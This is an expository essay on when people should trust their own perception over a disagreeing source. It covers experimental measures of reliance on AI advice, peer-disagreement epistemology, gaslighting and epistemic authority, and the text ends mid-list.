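# Doubting your own perception when a trusted source disagrees, and what this does to reliance on AI advice

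## What it means to doubt your own eyes because a trusted source disagrees

People sometimes give up a correct judgement about something they see, remember or know because a source they trust contradicts it. They also make the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong judgement when the source could have corrected it. Philosophers treat the choice between keeping a judgement and deferring to the source as a problem about evidence and authority. Psychologists and engineers run experiments to record what people do when a companion, an instrument or a computer program contradicts them. The source may now be a conversational AI system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people bring such systems everything from medical questions to relationship troubles.

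Pilots can have only seconds to choose between what they see and what an instrument tells them to do. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), a safety notice from the European air navigation organisation, describes a Boeing 747 and a BAe 146 that had just left the same airport. Both carried TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and gives two crews opposite instructions when their aircraft are about to meet. The 747's crew was told to descend and did so, while the BAe 146 pilot was told to climb. But he could see the 747, and it did not appear to be descending because its nose was still pointing up. A controller had also wrongly told him that the 747 was 1,000 feet above him and climbing. He went by what he saw and descended. The two aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

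EUROCONTROL wrote the bulletin to persuade crews to follow the system, and all seven of its events support doing so. The case therefore shows what the choice looks like, but it can't be used to estimate how often crews are right to trust what they see.

### Four changes that look the same from outside

If the pilot had climbed, an observer would have seen him defer to the instrument, but several quite different things could have been going on in his mind.

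Four different changes could have led the pilot to climb. His perception might have changed, so that he now saw the 747 descending where he had seen it climbing. Or the 747 might have looked the same while he came to believe it was descending, much as someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. He might still have thought his eyes were probably right, but with less confidence, and climbed because the consequences of a mistake would be so serious. Or only his conduct might have changed, if he was as sure as ever but climbed because the regulations required it.

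When a trusted source contradicts what people see, they may change what they say, what they believe or what they see, and experiments differ in which of these changes they can detect. An answer given aloud in front of others, as in Solomon Asch's line experiments of the 1950s, could reflect any of them. People who answer privately and are paid for accuracy lose most of their reason to say something they don't believe. Confidence ratings taken before and after the contradiction can show that a belief has weakened even if the person still holds it. A change in what someone sees is the hardest to establish, because nearly every method relies on the person's own report, which can change while the experience stays the same.

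A person can lose a lot of confidence in an answer without changing it, or change it after a small shift in confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Someone who goes from 95 per cent sure of A to 55 per cent sure of A has lost forty points of confidence but has not switched. Someone who goes from 55 per cent sure of A to 55 per cent sure of B has moved only ten points but has switched. Jones and colleagues therefore score the shift in confidence separately from whether the person switched to the adviser's answer.

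### The basic vocabulary

*Testimony* here means anything a person comes to believe on someone else's word or from a device's output. Examples include a friend's remark, a hospital record, and the word "Climb" on a cockpit display. This broad definition leaves open whether a machine can testify in the full sense, which philosophers dispute because it is unclear that a machine vouches for anything.

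*Trust* is an attitude towards a source, and *reliance* is acting on what the source puts forward. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust slightly differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which brings in what the truster stands to lose. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, treat reliance as behaviour that derives from trust, which probably fits many cases but not the distrustful bank customer.

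A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of people's choices. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may trust a system highly just because its output tends to match their own view, without ever having assessed the advice.

*Confidence* is a person's estimate of the chance that a given judgement is right. Some experimenters collect it as a percentage and others on a seven-point scale. The percentage is more useful for comparing confidence with accuracy, because a "5 out of 7" doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

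*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Someone who claims 80 per cent confidence in each of fifty judgements is well calibrated at that level if forty of them turn out correct. Trust in a source can also be calibrated, as when a user expects a tool to be right nine times in ten and it is right that often. Calibration is different from skill, since a person who is right barely more than half the time, and knows it, is perfectly calibrated but still often wrong. Calibrated trust in a tool also doesn't tell the user which outputs will be wrong.

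Psychologists also distinguish two reasons for going along with others. *Informational influence* is agreeing because one takes the other view as evidence of what is true. *Normative influence* is agreeing to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Machine advice can carry normative influence even though nobody needs a machine's approval, because the person using it often answers to an employer or an experimenter. A pilot who climbs purely because the regulations demand it is not treating the display as evidence.

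### First answer, advice, final answer

Many of the experiments share a design that psychologists developed for human advice and call the *judge-adviser system*. The "judge" is the person who has to decide, and the "adviser" is whoever or whatever supplies the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out a typical trial:

1. Participants read a profile of somebody.
2. They make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence.
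3. They see an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and pick out the features that the explanation highlighted, which shows that they read it.
4. They make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

The task and the form of the advice vary widely across studies. Schemmer and colleagues had people classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first from the text alone and then with a program's classification beside it, and paid them 12 cents for each correct decision. Jones and colleagues replaced the displayed classification with a conversation of up to five minutes. Other tasks are numerical. Participants in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* estimated the age of a face, saw another estimate and could then revise their own.

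Researchers need a person's first answer to tell whether advice influenced the final one. If a person and a tool both call a review fake, the person may have followed the tool or may have thought so all along. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice agree, so researchers cannot infer reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those four and analyze the ones where the first answer and the advice disagree.

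*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further and showed participants advice only when it differed from their first answer. This saves time, but participants knew the arrangement, so seeing no advice amounted to confirmation. Another variant shows the advice together with the question. That may be closer to how people use many tools, but researchers can't observe whether the advice changes someone's answer. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step form, in which people answer before seeing advice, in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it in a way that someone who sees the question and advice together would not.

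### Measuring how far people give way

The simplest measure is the *switch rate*, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the adviser's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "agreement fraction" as the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch rate improves on this by excluding cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start.

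For numerical answers researchers use the *weight of advice*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the formula:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a face is 30 years old, sees an estimate of 40 and revises to 34 has a weight of advice of 0.4, which is the 4-year revision divided by the 10-year gap between the first guess and the advice. Staying at 30 gives 0 and moving to 40 gives 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Averages can also be misleading, because a mean of 0.5 could come from people who always meet the advice halfway or from people who adopt it completely half the time and ignore it the other half.

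Neither measure takes any account of the truth. For that, researchers need to know who was right. *Over-reliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Since a person can be prone to one and not the other, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance needs both halves, and Schemmer and colleagues supply a pair of scores:

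- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who judge whether pairs of photographs show the same face. Each disagrees with a face-matching tool on ten pairs. The tool is right on six of these pairs and the person on four.

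| Ten disagreements | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, advice right, switched | 6 | 3 |
| First wrong, advice right, held (under-reliance) | 0 | 3 |
| First right, advice wrong, held | 1 | 4 |
| First right, advice wrong, switched (over-reliance) | 3 | 0 |
| **Switch rate** | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 6/6 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
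| **Final answers right** | 7/10 | 7/10 |

Accuracy alone would not distinguish Ana from Ben. Ana accepts every correction the tool offers but also gives up three of her four correct answers. Ben keeps all of his correct answers but rejects half the corrections.

Adding the two scores also gives a rough check on whether someone can tell good advice from bad. A person who switched at random with probability *p* would average *p* on relative AI reliance and 1 − *p* on relative self-reliance, so the two would add up to 1 on average. Ana's add up to 1.25 and Ben's to 1.50, so both seem somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, though ten cases are far too few to be sure.

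Published rates of over-reliance may not be comparable, because studies can calculate them differently. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of over-reliant switches by the number of all disagreements, which gives Ana a rate of 3 in 10. Dividing by only the cases in which she could have made that mistake gives 3 in 4. Some studies also count as over-reliance any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice.

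### Why switching is not in itself an error

Ana and Ben finish level only because the tool happened to be right in six disagreements out of ten. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the adviser is right, then the share that ends in a right answer is

*q* × relative AI reliance + (1 − *q*) × relative self-reliance.

If Ana and Ben keep their habits but use a tool that is right in nine out of ten disagreements, Ana averages 9.25 right answers in ten and Ben 5.5. With a tool that is right in only two out of ten, Ana averages 4 and Ben 9. So we can't tell much about whether someone is judging well from a high or low switch rate until we know whether they or the tool was more likely to be right.

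Researchers also label a switch as over-reliance in hindsight, when they know the answer. If a tool is right in nine disagreements out of ten and nothing distinguishes the tenth, a person who always switches will over-rely once, even though she had no better policy available. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors have no pattern a person could detect, someone who cares only about accuracy should always follow the source that does better on average. Judging case by case improves accuracy only when the errors have such a pattern.

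Their formal definition is hard to reconcile with that concession. It counts reliance as appropriate only when the person and the tool together outperform each of them alone. Someone who is right half the time and sensibly follows a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time can never meet this standard, because she does exactly as well as the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) handles this case better because its benchmark is the best result achievable by combining the person's information with the tool's. When the person has nothing to add, the best combination is to follow the tool.

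In the laboratory, *q* depends partly on the experimenter. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the sixteen reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they gave participants no figure for its accuracy. This is a reasonable way to collect enough errors to study, but it makes a habit of deferring look much worse than it would in ordinary use of the program, where it would serve someone well.

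The BAe 146 pilot's mistake was relying on his eyes to judge whether the 747 was climbing or descending, not simply preferring them to an instrument. His eyes were poor evidence on that point, the one that mattered, and they could not show him what the 747's crew would do next. EASA's *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, tells crews to follow an advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warns that the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered it. The United States regulator seems to leave slightly more to the crew. FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) treats declining an advisory after a definite sighting as a choice pilots can make, but adds that a crew who declines takes over responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

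## When disagreement is a reason to doubt your own senses

Aviation regulators have decided in advance when a pilot should set aside what he sees. Most people have no such rule for when someone tells them their eyes are wrong. They start by trusting their eyes. A woman who sees a cup on the table believes it is there without first testing her eyesight. Philosophers ask what entitles her to that belief, and how much someone else's disagreement should weaken it.

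### Trusting the senses without proof

Nobody can prove that their senses are reliable without using them. Suppose the woman wants to check her colour vision. She looks at a wall, sees red, concludes that the wall is red and notes that her vision got one right. After a hundred walls she has a perfect score, but she has only compared her vision with itself. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, and Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers it clearly illegitimate. She could use a colour chart or ask a friend, but she would need her senses to read the chart or hear the answer, and she hasn't proved that they are reliable for that either.

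Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that when it looks to someone as though there is a hand in front of her, she has some justification for believing it simply because it looks that way. She doesn't also need a reason to believe that her eyes work or that she is awake. Pryor calls this view dogmatism, but the name is misleading because the perceiver can lose her justification if contrary evidence turns up. He also distinguishes having a justified belief from being able to defend it, and borrows Robert Audi's comparison to a little child, who can have a good character without being able to argue that they do.

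Pryor limits immediate justification to what the experience itself presents, though he admits that it is hard to say where that ends. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge and believes that he is out of fuel has seen only that it reads "E", and he infers the rest from what he knows about cars. The BAe 146 pilot seems closer to the driver, because he needed a further belief about how aircraft descend to infer the 747's flight path from its raised nose, and that belief led him to the wrong conclusion.

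Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, sets out an alternative in which experience supports a belief about the cup only against a background of presuppositions, such as that the senses are working normally, but people may be rationally entitled to accept these without evidence. So the woman doesn't need a proof on this account either. The dispute matters a good deal for answering sceptics but less for someone whose friend has just contradicted her, because on both accounts a particular reason for doubt can take away her justification.

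Richard Foley and Keith Lehrer extend the point from perception to memory and reasoning. Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) treats trust in one's own faculties as something every inquirer needs. Lehrer's *Self-Trust* (1997) tries to defend the circularity of using one's own judgement to justify trusting it. He argues that someone who accepts that she is trustworthy in what she accepts can apply that principle to itself, and he compares the principle to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones and also rests on them. This may reassure someone who already trusts herself, but it offers little to someone who has begun to doubt her own mind, because she would have to rely on the judgement she doubts.

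### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Philosophers call a reason to give up or weaken a belief a *defeater*, and they usually follow John Pollock in distinguishing two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, a stick half under water looks bent, but it feels straight to someone who runs a finger along it. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the source of the belief is unreliable in the circumstances. Suppose someone sees a wall that looks red, then notices a red lamp shining on it. The lamp is no evidence that the wall is white, since a red wall would look red in that light too. But the person can no longer tell the colour by looking, so they should stop believing that the wall is red without concluding that it isn't.

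Pryor lists four kinds of defeaters: evidence that the belief is false, evidence that perception can't settle the matter in these circumstances, evidence that the senses are malfunctioning, and evidence that explains away the appearance. He counts only ordinary evidence, the kind a scientist or a passer-by would use, so the bare possibility that a demon is deceiving everybody is not a defeater. But if a ticker tape ran across the bottom of someone's visual field with the message that she was a brain in a vat, that would count as one.

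Testimony can rebut the man's belief ("I painted that wall white") or undercut it ("there's a red bulb in that lamp"). It can do the same to a memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sister who remembers the family piano in the small den, while her sibling remembers it in the main living area. Because she grew up in the same house and is generally intelligent, her word is a good reason to think the piano wasn't in the living area.

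One speaker can also supply both defeaters at once. In an example by Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, a man sees someone he knows, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Suppose Tom's mother then tells him that Tom was miles away at the time and that his identical twin was in the library. Her remark about Tom's whereabouts rebuts the man's belief, and her remark about the twin undercuts it by explaining why he would have seen the same face either way. If he later learns that she is a habitual liar and that there is no twin, he can go back to believing what he saw.

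A flat contradiction, such as "No, the wall is white," is harder to classify. It is evidence about the wall, but it is also a sign that something has gone wrong with one of the two people, and it doesn't show which one.

### Evidence about how well you are judging

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five people who finish dinner and agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill evenly. Two of them, who are friends, work out the shares in their heads. He gets $43 and she gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has had more wine. Christensen thinks it obvious that the first diner should become less sure of $43, and somewhat less obvious that he should consider the two answers about equally likely.

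The friend's answer gives the first diner *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well he has judged, but it doesn't change the bill or the rules of arithmetic. In an interview with 3:16, Christensen calls this kind of evidence weird and indirect, and says it bears on a claim by bearing on the reliability of one's thinking about that claim.

Philosophers often illustrate this with a pilot who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. A controller then tells her that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which can impair her reasoning while she still feels clear-headed. Even if she did the sum correctly, so that her figures guarantee the answer, it would be reckless to trust it. Repeating the sum won't help much, because the lack of oxygen could affect her second attempt too. Kelly (2010) makes the same point about drink and fatigue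 in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. A person who reasons flawlessly while drunk should still be less confident in the result.

The red lamp makes the look of the wall a poor guide to its colour for anyone in the room. The pilot may be badly placed to do the sum, but a rested colleague on the ground could take the same figures and rely on the result. Doubts about eyesight often involve both problems. Someone who learns that her medicine distorts colours learns that the look of the wall is a poor guide and that she is badly placed to judge it.

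This sort of evidence can undermine even a belief you were very sure of beforehand. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket has three six-digit numbers whose sum must be compared with the winning number. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds no match, but she adds them up and says she has won. He started out 99.9999 per cent sure that the ticket would lose, but if she isn't joking, his confidence should drop a lot, because his sum is no more trustworthy than hers.

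### How far to move when an equal disagrees

Philosophers call the friend at dinner an *epistemic peer*. *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, a handbook chapter, defines peers as people in equally good positions to judge a question, so that they are equally likely to be right about it. Elga requires only that you would have expected the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

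On the *equal-weight view*, which Elga defends and Christensen largely shares, someone who disagrees with a peer should think it no more likely that she is right than that the peer is. More exactly, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been before thinking the question through, had she known then what she has since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose she knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would have expected him to be the mistaken one in 80 per cent of their hot-weather disagreements. Then on a hot day she should be 80 per cent sure that the mistake is his. The same rule applies to advisers who are better or worse judges than she is, and philosophers have worked out several ways to express it mathematically.

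She cannot use her own answer as evidence that her friend is wrong. "It's $43, and my friend said $45, so he must have made a mistake" assumes the point in dispute. Christensen compares the situation to two watches of the same make and age, yours showing 4:10 and your friend's 4:20. The disagreement is as much evidence that your watch is slow as that your friend's is fast, and it doesn't matter which one you are wearing.

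Elga supports the view with the bootstrapping argument. Two friends of equal ability watch a race, and one sees Horse A win while the other sees Horse B win. Suppose the first is entitled to be 70 per cent sure that she is right, both in this race and in every later one on which they disagree. If the races are independent, then after a hundred such disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this conclusion is absurd even if she really is the better judge.

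Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, took a different position, which Elga calls the *right-reasons view*. On this view, when two people read the same evidence differently, at most one has read it correctly, and that person may keep her belief. This reflects the idea that someone else's mistake shouldn't undermine a good judgement. But people in a dispute usually can't tell who made the mistake, so advice to stand firm if they are right is of little use to them.

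Kelly later moved away from this position. In his 2010 paper, he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each examines it separately and wrongly declares it unsound. Kelly argues that she should become less certain, because she has no independent way to tell who made the mistake. He now holds the *total-evidence view*, which counts both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, with weights that vary from case to case. A correct proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but probably not those of an entire profession.

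Kelly still rejects equal weight, because he thinks it lets opinions displace the evidence behind them. If two people each misread some evidence and then discover that they agree, the equal-weight view seems to make their groundless belief reasonable. He also imagines a weather machine that predicts rain with 70 per cent reliability, about as well as he and his peers do. A colleague's forecast and the machine's reading are connected with the weather in much the same way, so it would be odd to treat them as different sorts of evidence. Brian Weatherson objects more generally that able philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself, so its supporters seem bound to give it up, or at least to hold it with less confidence.

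The dispute between Kelly and Elga matters less for a quick glance than for a reasoned judgement. When two people watch a close finish in a race, each can rely only on how it looked. Once they compare notes, they share two equally strong impressions that support opposite conclusions. Kelly agrees with Elga that both people should then suspend judgement.

Christensen argues that two people who disagree can't always settle the matter by accepting that both are being reasonable. He gives the example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One is 65 per cent confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other is 65 per cent confident in the only alternative, which calls for a different treatment. He thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that her colleague's opinion has just as much support and then order the painful treatment anyway.

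### Whether you can treat yourself as an instrument

The comparison with watches assumes that a person can look at her own judgement from outside, as a device with a certain success rate. David Enoch calls such a device a truthometer, and in *Not just a truthometer* (2010) he argues that people can't and shouldn't see themselves that way. To estimate how reliable a friend is, a person has to decide when he has been right, and she relies partly on her own beliefs to do so. So if he now says something she believes is false, that also counts against his reliability, and she may end up trusting him somewhat less than herself.

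On Enoch's view, the woman who believes Horse A won holds it against her friend that Horse A won and he said it didn't. To her this is a fact about the race, although an onlooker would describe it as a fact about her opinion. Enoch isn't claiming that the woman's belief deserves extra credit because it is hers.

Christensen had already considered and rejected a similar thought. Before the race, each friend would have agreed that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that her own answer would seem convincing to her, so she had already allowed for that. Using your own judgment to keep track of a friend's errors is also risky, because some of those errors may be yours.

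Enoch's point is strongest where there is no outside check. With a photo-finish camera, the two friends can find out how often each has been right, and then treat themselves much as they would treat two watches. No such check exists for many moral or philosophical questions, or for a private conversation that two people remember differently.

### A friend who says that nobody is there

Suppose Nora is having dinner with her flatmates Sam and Leah. She asks Sam to pass the water, and Leah says, apparently sincerely, that Sam isn't here today. Nora has lived with both of them for years and has always thought Leah's eyesight and good sense as reliable as her own. Nearly everyone agrees that Nora may go on believing that Sam is there, but the theories differ over why.

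The right-reasons view gives the shortest explanation, which is that Sam is there and Nora has judged correctly. On the total-evidence view, she has far more evidence than a glimpse of a finishing line would give her. She can see Sam in good light and hear him talk, and he has just handed her the water. Leah's word is some evidence against this, but it is weak in comparison. Enoch would add that Nora may treat Leah's remark as a reason to think Leah less reliable.

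The equal-weight view appears to give the wrong answer, since Nora and Leah started out as peers. Christensen addresses a version of this problem in his restaurant example. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner could have stuck with $43. He would have an independent reason to do so, because checking an answer against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently skipped the check. Elga similarly argues that, before doing the sum, the diner would have expected that if his friend's answer ever struck him as insane, the friend would be the one who was wrong.

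But Leah presumably finds Nora's claim insane too. Elga accepts that when each finds the other's answer absurd, they may again have to consider each other equally likely to be right, depending on what they would have expected of such an exchange beforehand. So Nora needs some difference between herself and Leah that doesn't depend on whether Sam is there.

Jennifer Lackey, whose work on disagreement includes a case much like this one, argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008) that how much weight a disagreement deserves depends on how much justified confidence a person had to begin with and on what she knows about her own situation. Nora knows that she isn't joking and hasn't taken any drugs, but she can't be as sure of either about Leah. Two healthy, sincere people almost never disagree about whether a familiar person is sitting across the table,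 so something strange must have happened to one of them, and Nora can rule out more of the strange explanations for herself than for Leah. She can't rule out all of them, because a person who is hallucinating may feel quite well.

Brian Besong argues that Lackey's view goes wrong in a variation on the Grabit case, and that weaker versions of it leave unclear when high justified confidence should matter. The original case already shows this difficulty, since a clear view of Tom's face justifies great confidence until someone who knows the family mentions a twin.

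Small changes to the dinner example can also reverse the conclusion. If Nora started a medicine that morning that is known to cause hallucinations, she should take Leah seriously on both the equal-weight and total-evidence views. On the strictest right-reasons view, she could still ignore the warning as long as Sam is in fact there, which seems to me a decisive objection to that view. Nora also has much more reason to doubt herself if four more guests say separately that the chair is empty. But as Kelly stresses, extra reports count for little unless they are independent, so four guests who had agreed on a prank with Leah would add almost nothing to her word.

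### From trusting yourself to trusting other people

Foley and Linda Zagzebski both argue that a person who trusts her own faculties can't consistently refuse all trust to other people's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She trusts her eyes, memory and reasoning, although she has no proof of their reliability that doesn't use them.
2. Other people have much the same eyes, memory and reasoning.
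3. Whatever makes it reasonable for her to trust her own faculties without proof therefore makes it reasonable to give other people's some initial trust as well.

In a passage that Christensen quotes, Foley writes that a person's presumption in favour of someone else's opinion fails when the two disagree, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". He makes two exceptions. She may defer to someone she has special reason to think better placed, and she should suspend judgement if she knows the other person is equally well placed. So a stranger's contradiction would leave her belief unchanged. Christensen replies that the conflict is evidence of a mistake that could be on either side, and she can't count it only against the stranger.

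Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a reflective person trusts her own conscientious effort to get at the truth, and owes the same kind of trust to others when she finds the same effort in them. Her own beliefs therefore get no automatic priority in a conflict, which she should settle by asking which belief survives further honest reflection. Zagzebski also defends preemption, the stronger claim that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons.

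In a 2014 essay, Elizabeth Fricker resists the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. One reason to resist it is that people can't stop using their own eyes but can often do without someone else's report. If self-trust is reasonable only because it is unavoidable, that reason doesn't extend to trusting others. Defenders of the argument can reply that being unavoidable doesn't make something reasonable, so self-trust must have some better basis, which may also support trusting others.

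Similar faculties also don't guarantee honesty. Leah's eyes may be as good as Nora's, but Leah can lie about what she sees. Nora doesn't run that risk with her own eyes, though they may still fail her.

### How gaslighting exploits a reasonable doubt

The word *gaslighting* comes from a play and its film versions. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband secretly searches the attic at night, and the lamps downstairs dim when he lights the gas there. When his wife, Paula, notices, he tells her she is imagining it. He also hides objects and persuades her that she has lost them.

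Kate Abramson, in *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014), describes gaslighting as manipulation aimed at making someone feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs are so groundless that they seem crazy. The gaslighter may not be fully aware of what he is doing, but he wants to put his view beyond challenge by leaving her unable to take her own judgement seriously, not just to win an argument. Some students say they have felt gaslit by AI systems, which stretches this definition unless a system can have such an aim.

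Abramson thinks gaslighting is wrong mainly because of how it treats a person morally. In *Epistemic Dimensions of Gaslighting* (2019), Andrew Spear argues that this account omits something important, and he connects gaslighting with peer disagreement and self-trust. The target usually has good reason to take the gaslighter seriously, because he is a husband or friend whose judgement she has relied on. The gaslighter uses that reason to attack her trust in her own faculties.

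The husband in the film gives Paula every sort of defeater. He rebuts what she saw by saying "the lights didn't dim", and undercuts it by saying "you imagine things". By making objects go missing, he also manufactures higher-order evidence. A sensible person with this evidence might well lose confidence, just as the mathematician should when her colleagues reject a sound proof. Paula's doubt therefore needn't show that she is gullible or irrational, since much of the fault lies in the evidence he has given her.

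Elga's bootstrapping argument also works in the other direction. He notes that giving one's own judgements less weight than a peer's is just as illegitimate as giving them more. If Paula defers to her husband whenever they disagree and counts each disagreement as her mistake, she builds up a long record of error. Her husband's word is the only evidence for most of that record, so she can't use it as a separate reason to believe him the next time.

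Honest correction can look much like gaslighting in a single exchange. An honest friend may be wrong, and a gaslighter may be right about a particular detail. They differ in their aims, which the listener can't observe directly. She can observe whether the doubt is about one thing or about her mind in general, and how the other person reacts when she tries to check. "There's a red bulb in that lamp" gives her something to look at. "You imagine things" casts doubt on anything she might find by looking, so she needs a check that doesn't depend on her senses alone or on the speaker's word. Paula gets one when a detective visits the house and sees the lamps dim too.

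Sometimes an honest person has to cast doubt on a whole faculty. A doctor may need to tell a patient that her memory is failing, and the patient can't test this by consulting her memory. But unlike Paula's husband, who keeps visitors away from her, the doctor can show the patient the test results, let her bring a relative and help her get a second opinion.

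## Whether to defer completely to a better source, and whether an AI system can be one

The friends who disagreed about a restaurant bill were equally good at the sum, but a patient who disagrees with her doctor knows much less about medicine than the doctor does. Philosophers mostly accept that she should give the doctor's opinion more weight than her own. They disagree about whether her own reasons should count at all.

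### Letting an authority's word replace your own reasons

The strictest answer comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority gives people *preemptive* reasons, which replace the reasons they already had. In an example of Linda Zagzebski's, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops because the light is red, without weighing that against her hurry or the price of a ticket. Raz thought that an authority is normally justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following its directives than by trying to work out what to do themselves.

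Zagzebski carries this over to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something gives a person a reason to believe it, and that reason replaces her other reasons on the matter. Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the person doesn't have to forget those other reasons. A patient may remember why she thought she had only strained a muscle, but she no longer counts those reasons for or against her doctor's diagnosis. Zagzebski thinks a person may treat someone as an authority when she judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself.

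Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out a difference between laws and beliefs. Parliament can give drivers a reason to keep left that they didn't have before it passed the law, but a doctor can't create a reason to believe a diagnosis in that way. If she has no good grounds for the diagnosis, her word is only misleading. So Keren, who also defends preemption, thinks an authority on facts passes on good reasons she already has.

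### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski adopts, compares what happens over many cases. Suppose Tess and an experienced guide each say whether a distant bird is a hawk, for 100 birds. Tess is right 70 per cent of the time and the guide 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The argument then runs:

1. Both should be right about 63 birds and both wrong about 3, and for these it makes no difference whose answer Tess gives.
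2. They should disagree about the other 34, with the guide right about 27 and Tess right about 7.
3. If Tess always adopts the guide's answer, she gets 90 right.
4. If she keeps her own answer in half the disagreements, with no clue to who is right in which, she averages only 80.
5. Every time she keeps her own answer she lowers her expected score, so she does best by never overriding the guide.

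Zagzebski also compares people with rats, as Lackey reports. When a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest, people tend to predict green about 75 per cent of the time and are right in about 62.5 per cent of cases. Rats always choose green, so they are right in 75 per cent.

Raz's argument depends on his stated assumption that there is "no other relevant information available". Suppose that in ten of the disagreements the bird flew close to Tess while a tree blocked the guide's view, and Tess was right about six of those ten. If she overrides the guide only in those ten cases, she gets 92 right, more than either of them would alone. For a yes-or-no question, a person gains by overriding a better source whenever she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time.

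Lackey rejects complete deference (preemption), but one of her examples helps its defenders. In it, someone knows that she is poor at recognising sexism and that her colleague is excellent at it. If she treats the colleague's opinion as one more piece of evidence, her own bias may affect how she weighs it.

Keren thinks that Raz's argument works for some decisions but not for beliefs. Raz's own example was whether to sell some shares, where failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If Tess does so for all 34 disputed birds, she ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, compared with the guide's 90 true and 10 false. Whether that is better depends on how bad it is to be wrong, but a person who wants above all to avoid false beliefs can do better than the authority by not always deferring.

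He also denies that being the better judge is enough to make someone an authority. In his example, Al knows he is hopeless on some question and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al would be more likely to be right if he believed Sue, but he still wouldn't have a good reason to believe what she says.

### Whether the authority has already counted your reasons

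In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption without relying on track records. They argue that an authority's opinion works like the news that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. Someone who learns what an authority thinks usually also has reason to believe that the authority has examined her evidence and judged it better than she could, so her own reading of that evidence should no longer count.

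Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had that experience too and was much better at working out what followed from it. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice, and any conclusion of hers that differs from his is probably worse.

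Grundmann limits this argument in three ways. The expert's word replaces Sara's reasons only if she has no reason to think:

- that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks;
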